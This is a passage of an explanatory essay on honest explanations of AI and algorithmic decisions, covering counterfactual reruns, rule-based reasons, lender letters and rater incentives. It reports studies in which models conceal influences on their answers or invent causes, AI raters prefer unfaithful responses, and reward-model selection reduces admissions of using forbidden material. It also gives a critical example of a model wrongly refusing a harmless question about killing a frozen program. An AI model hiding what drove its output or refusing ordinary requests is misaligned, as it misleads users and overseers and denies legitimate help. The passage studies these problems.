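Companies can handle all these cases by changing factors in combination, but the number of runs grows quickly. Five factors can combine in 31 ways, which means 930 runs at 30 runs each. Testing whether each factor is sufficient, as well as whether it is necessary, takes fewer runs. *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (2020) measures how necessary a factor is by changing it alone and counting how often the decision changes. It measures how sufficient the factor is by holding it fixed, varying everything else and checking whether the decision stays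 the same. The missed payment would score zero for necessity but the maximum for sufficiency, so the applicant could learn that it was enough to cause the rejection by itself.

This doesn't always produce a short answer. According to *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026), necessary reasons are more compact, which suits people's preference for brevity, but some decisions have none. Sufficient reasons always exist in at least some form, but there may be many. In the paper's worked example, one method found a single necessary reason and another found eight sufficient reasons. A short explanation is possible for Lender B's applicant. Fixing any two of the six problems recovers at most 24 points, and fixing any three recovers at least 30, so the lender can truthfully write "We would have approved your loan if any three of these six problems had not applied."

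### Letting rules make the decision

The lender can write that sentence without any reruns because it can read the deductions from its own formula. If fixed rules or a simple scoring system make the decision, a program can derive the explanation from them, so a language model doesn't have to come up with reasons.

*On The Reasons Behind Decisions* (2020) sets out when a program may use "because" to explain a decision. In its example, Susan is a first-time applicant who passed the entrance exam and has high grades but no work experience. The rules admit her "because" she passed the exam and has high grades, and the word is justified because no other combination of her details would have been enough. If two combinations had each been enough, neither would be the complete reason.

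The paper offers a second wording for an applicant with both a missed payment and a high debt, either of which is enough for a refusal. The program changes one fact, runs the rules again and finds the reason that remains. The lender could then write, "We would have refused you even if you had never missed a payment, because you owe more than $10,000." This tells the applicant about both obstacles and doesn't suggest that removing one is enough.

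The same approach works for robots. *Temporal Counterfactual Explanations of Behaviour Tree Decisions* (2025) describes a robot controlled by a behaviour tree, a branching chart of checks and actions. The robot ends a task because its measure of the user's frustration is 0.8, and it would have repeated an exercise if the measure had been 0.7 or lower. A program can read both the number and the threshold from the chart. It would still have to translate them for a lay user, perhaps as "I stopped because you seemed frustrated", but that leaves out how the robot estimated frustration.

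When a rule makes only part of a decision, citing it faithfully explains only that part. Suppose a lender has a rule against loans for non-essential purposes, and a language model labels the purpose of each application. If casual wording makes the model more likely to output "non-essential", the refusal letter can cite the rule and the label correctly but still omit the influence of the wording. The lender would have to test the labels by rerunning the model on reworded applications, or ask applicants to choose the purpose from a list.

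A faithful account of a rule also doesn't show that the rule is fair or that the applicant can satisfy it. The family that was refused public housing was told the right rule, but would have failed another even if they had met that one. Some decisions are also hard to reduce to rules. A chatbot company, for example, can't list every request that its model should decline. Written rules, such as a lender's debt limit, are most practical for loans, benefits and admissions, where people also most need to know the reason for a decision.

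### Wording what is known and what is not

Even after testing, a company often knows only part of the reason for a model's decision. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) sorts models' explanations of influenced answers into those that disclose the influence, those that make up another cause and those that evade the question. Its example of evasion is "My selection reflects multiple factors and preferences." An honest admission of ignorance also gives no cause, but it states exactly what is unknown.

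A company can keep an explanation honest by labelling an argument for the decision as an argument, quoting a rule only if it applied the rule, reporting what it tested, and saying what it doesn't know. The three rewritten explanations below, including their figures, are invented for illustration.

The first example is a model's refusal to explain how to kill a frozen program. Its original explanation might be "I can't help with that because it would promote violence." Here the model claims that it can't answer, that a concern about violence caused the refusal, and that the request was violent. It has no evidence for any of these claims.

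| Rewritten refusal | What the sentence claims about the model |
|---|---|
| "I declined your question about a frozen program." | Only that it declined, which the conversation shows |
| "I can't tell what made me decline." | That it has no information about the cause |
| "I see nothing harmful in the question, so here is how to close the program." | Nothing about the cause, since this is a judgement of the request |

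If the company had rerun the request, it could add that the model answered 29 out of 30 times when "close" replaced "kill" in the request, compared with 4 out of 30 times with the original wording. The user would then know which word to change.

In the second illustration, a shopping assistant writes, "I picked these headphones for you because they are light and have a long battery life." A separate ranking system picked the headphones, and the assistant had no information about how that system chose them.

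| Rewritten recommendation | What the sentence claims about the system |
|---|---|
| "Our ranking system put these headphones first." | Which program made the choice |
| "It considers your past purchases, customer reviews and payments from sellers, and this seller paid." | What information it used, but not how much each part counted |
| "Without the payment, they would have come fourth." | The result of running the ranking again |
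| "They weigh 180 grams, which fits your request for a light pair." | Nothing about the ranking, since this is an argument for buying them |

The assistant can write the middle two sentences only if the shop gives it the information. A shop can usually rerun its ranking without the payment, so it has little excuse for telling customers that the effect is unknown.

In the third example, a lender classifies an applicant as high-risk. The first version of the lender's letter reads, "We rated you high-risk because borrowing for a vacation suggests poor financial priorities."

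| Rewritten classification | What the sentence claims about the model |
|---|---|
| "A language model rated your application high-risk, and we refused the loan on that basis." | What part it played |
| "It cited the vacation, but the rating stayed the same in 30 runs when we changed the purpose to home repairs." | That this change alone made no difference |
| "It rated a more formally worded version with the same figures low-risk in 26 of 30 runs." | That the rewording usually changed the rating |
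| "We don't know what else affected the rating." | That the tests did not cover everything |
| "A member of staff will now reconsider your application without the rating." | Nothing, since this is what the lender will do |

The second sentence doesn't prove that the vacation had no influence, because another factor might have been enough by itself. The third doesn't show which part of the rewording mattered. The letter is accurate because it reports the tests without presenting them as a complete account of the decision. It also shows that the lender had no good basis for the refusal. A lender that discovers this should correct the decision, not just explain it well.

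### A short answer first

A company can put the loan decision, its main reason and the next step in the first few lines, since few applicants want to read about 30 runs of a model first. It can provide the rule, the data on file, the test results and the remaining factors on request. Some participants in the experiment by Sun and colleagues wanted a summary first, though the experiment didn't show that starting with one improves people's judgement.

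Many readers will never open the second layer, so the first has to be safe to rely on by itself. It can leave out detail, but not facts the reader needs for their next step to succeed. For the family refused public housing, the first layer should include both the asset limit and the home they owned. In the headphones example, it should include the seller's payment, because a shopper who doesn't know about it has no reason to ask for more. The wording of the housing regulation and the other criteria used to rank the headphones can go in the second layer.

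A second layer also lets a company serve people who want different things. Someone who plans to reapply can open the list of changes that would help, and someone who suspects a mistake can open the data on file. If a language model answers their follow-up questions, the company should give it the rules and test results. Otherwise the model could invent a reason in any answer.

### Arguments to weigh or reports to rely on

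Researchers disagree about how much of this effort is worthwhile. Herrewijnen and colleagues consider self-explanations very plausible but "questionably faithful", and they doubt that current tests can settle whether the explanations are faithful. They propose treating self-explanations as arguments for a person to evaluate, and judging them by actionability, meaning how well they help people make informed decisions and act on them. For example, a model could present the evidence for and against several diagnoses and let the doctor decide. They also suggest having different models argue for different views, so that a group doesn't settle on one answer too early.

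In the hospital, this proposal avoids the problem of unfaithful reasons because the model has made no decision to explain. The doctor can check each argument against the patient's records, so it doesn't matter how the model came to write it. The experiment on false trust gives some support for showing both sides.

Others put faithfulness first because people can mistake a plausible explanation for the model's real reasoning, as a judge does in Jacovi and Goldberg's example. Calling the text an argument helps only if the judge understands the label and stops treating the text as the model's reasoning. The problem is worse for a rejected applicant. The lender has already decided, so the applicant has no decision to make and wants to know what led to the rejection.

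The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Herrewijnen and colleagues also write that "an unfaithful explanation cannot be safely acted upon". They want explanations to be both faithful and actionable, and don't treat actionability as a substitute for faithfulness. They warn that in high-stakes settings, a fluent but unfaithful explanation may be more misleading than no explanation.

Their position still has a problem. If people can safely act only on faithful explanations, and existing tests can't establish whether an explanation is faithful, nobody can tell which ones are safe to act on. Herrewijnen and colleagues suggest measuring whether explanations improve people's decisions. That would show whether a kind of explanation helps on average, but not whether a particular applicant's letter is right.

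A company can avoid part of this difficulty by testing only the claim that the reader will act on, instead of the whole explanation. If a lender tells an applicant that owing $2,000 less would have led to approval, it can rerun the application with that lower debt. This test doesn't require a general theory of how the model reasons. The objections that Herrewijnen and colleagues raise still apply. These include answers that vary between runs and answers that change after trivial edits, but the lender can estimate both effects by repeating the test and making irrelevant edits. Testing works less well for a claim like "Your religion played no part", because no single test can confirm it.

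### What readers and raters reward

If every message ends with "I can't be sure why I wrote this", readers will probably stop noticing the caveat, and it doesn't help them tell a reliable explanation from an unreliable one. A caveat is more useful if it changes with the evidence, as in "We tested the vacation but not your address."

Expressions of doubt can affect readers even when they carry no information. In an experiment by Sun and colleagues, such statements made people accept fewer answers, so unfounded doubt could also make people reject sound explanations. Steyvers and colleagues tested a more useful approach, which is to match the wording to the model's internal confidence. These experiments concerned doubt about answers, and people may respond differently to doubt about reasons.

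An honest company may also look worse than one that invents confident reasons. The experiment on false trust suggests this, since participants rated one-sided arguments highly. A company that selects explanations by their ratings would tend to favor invented reasons over honest admissions.

AI raters can have a similar preference. In *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025), GPT-4o scored pairs of responses that gave the same answer to the same question after a cue had influenced the model. Only one response in each pair acknowledged the cue. GPT-4o preferred the other, unfaithful response 63% to 71% of the time, depending on which model had written it.

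Repeated selection makes the effect stronger. When Ferreira and colleagues generated 16 responses to each algebra problem and kept the one that a reward model scored highest, the share of correct answers rose from 75.2% to 93.6%. Admissions of using the forbidden solutions fell from 2.7% to 1.7%.

They tried to correct this by giving the reward model evidence about the decision. They had the model answer each question again without the forbidden material. If the answer changed, they added a sentence to the original response saying that the model had used the material, and the reward model scored the response with that sentence included. Concealing the influence therefore no longer gave a response an advantage.

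In the test with gender stereotypes, ordinary training with one reward model raised the share of unfaithful explanations from 13.7% to 20.8%, and training with the added sentence lowered it to 10.7%. The same version did not help on the algebra problems, where 28.3% of explanations were unfaithful, compared with 27.2% after ordinary training. Another version, which added the sentence only when the forbidden material had led to the correct answer, reduced the share to 23.6%.

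The method requires developers to know in advance which influence to remove, so it can't penalise a model for hiding one that nobody suspects. Companies could still apply the same idea to human raters, who can't reward accuracy if they see only a polished paragraph about a vacation. Showing them that the rejection stood when the vacation was removed would give them a reason to mark the paragraph down.
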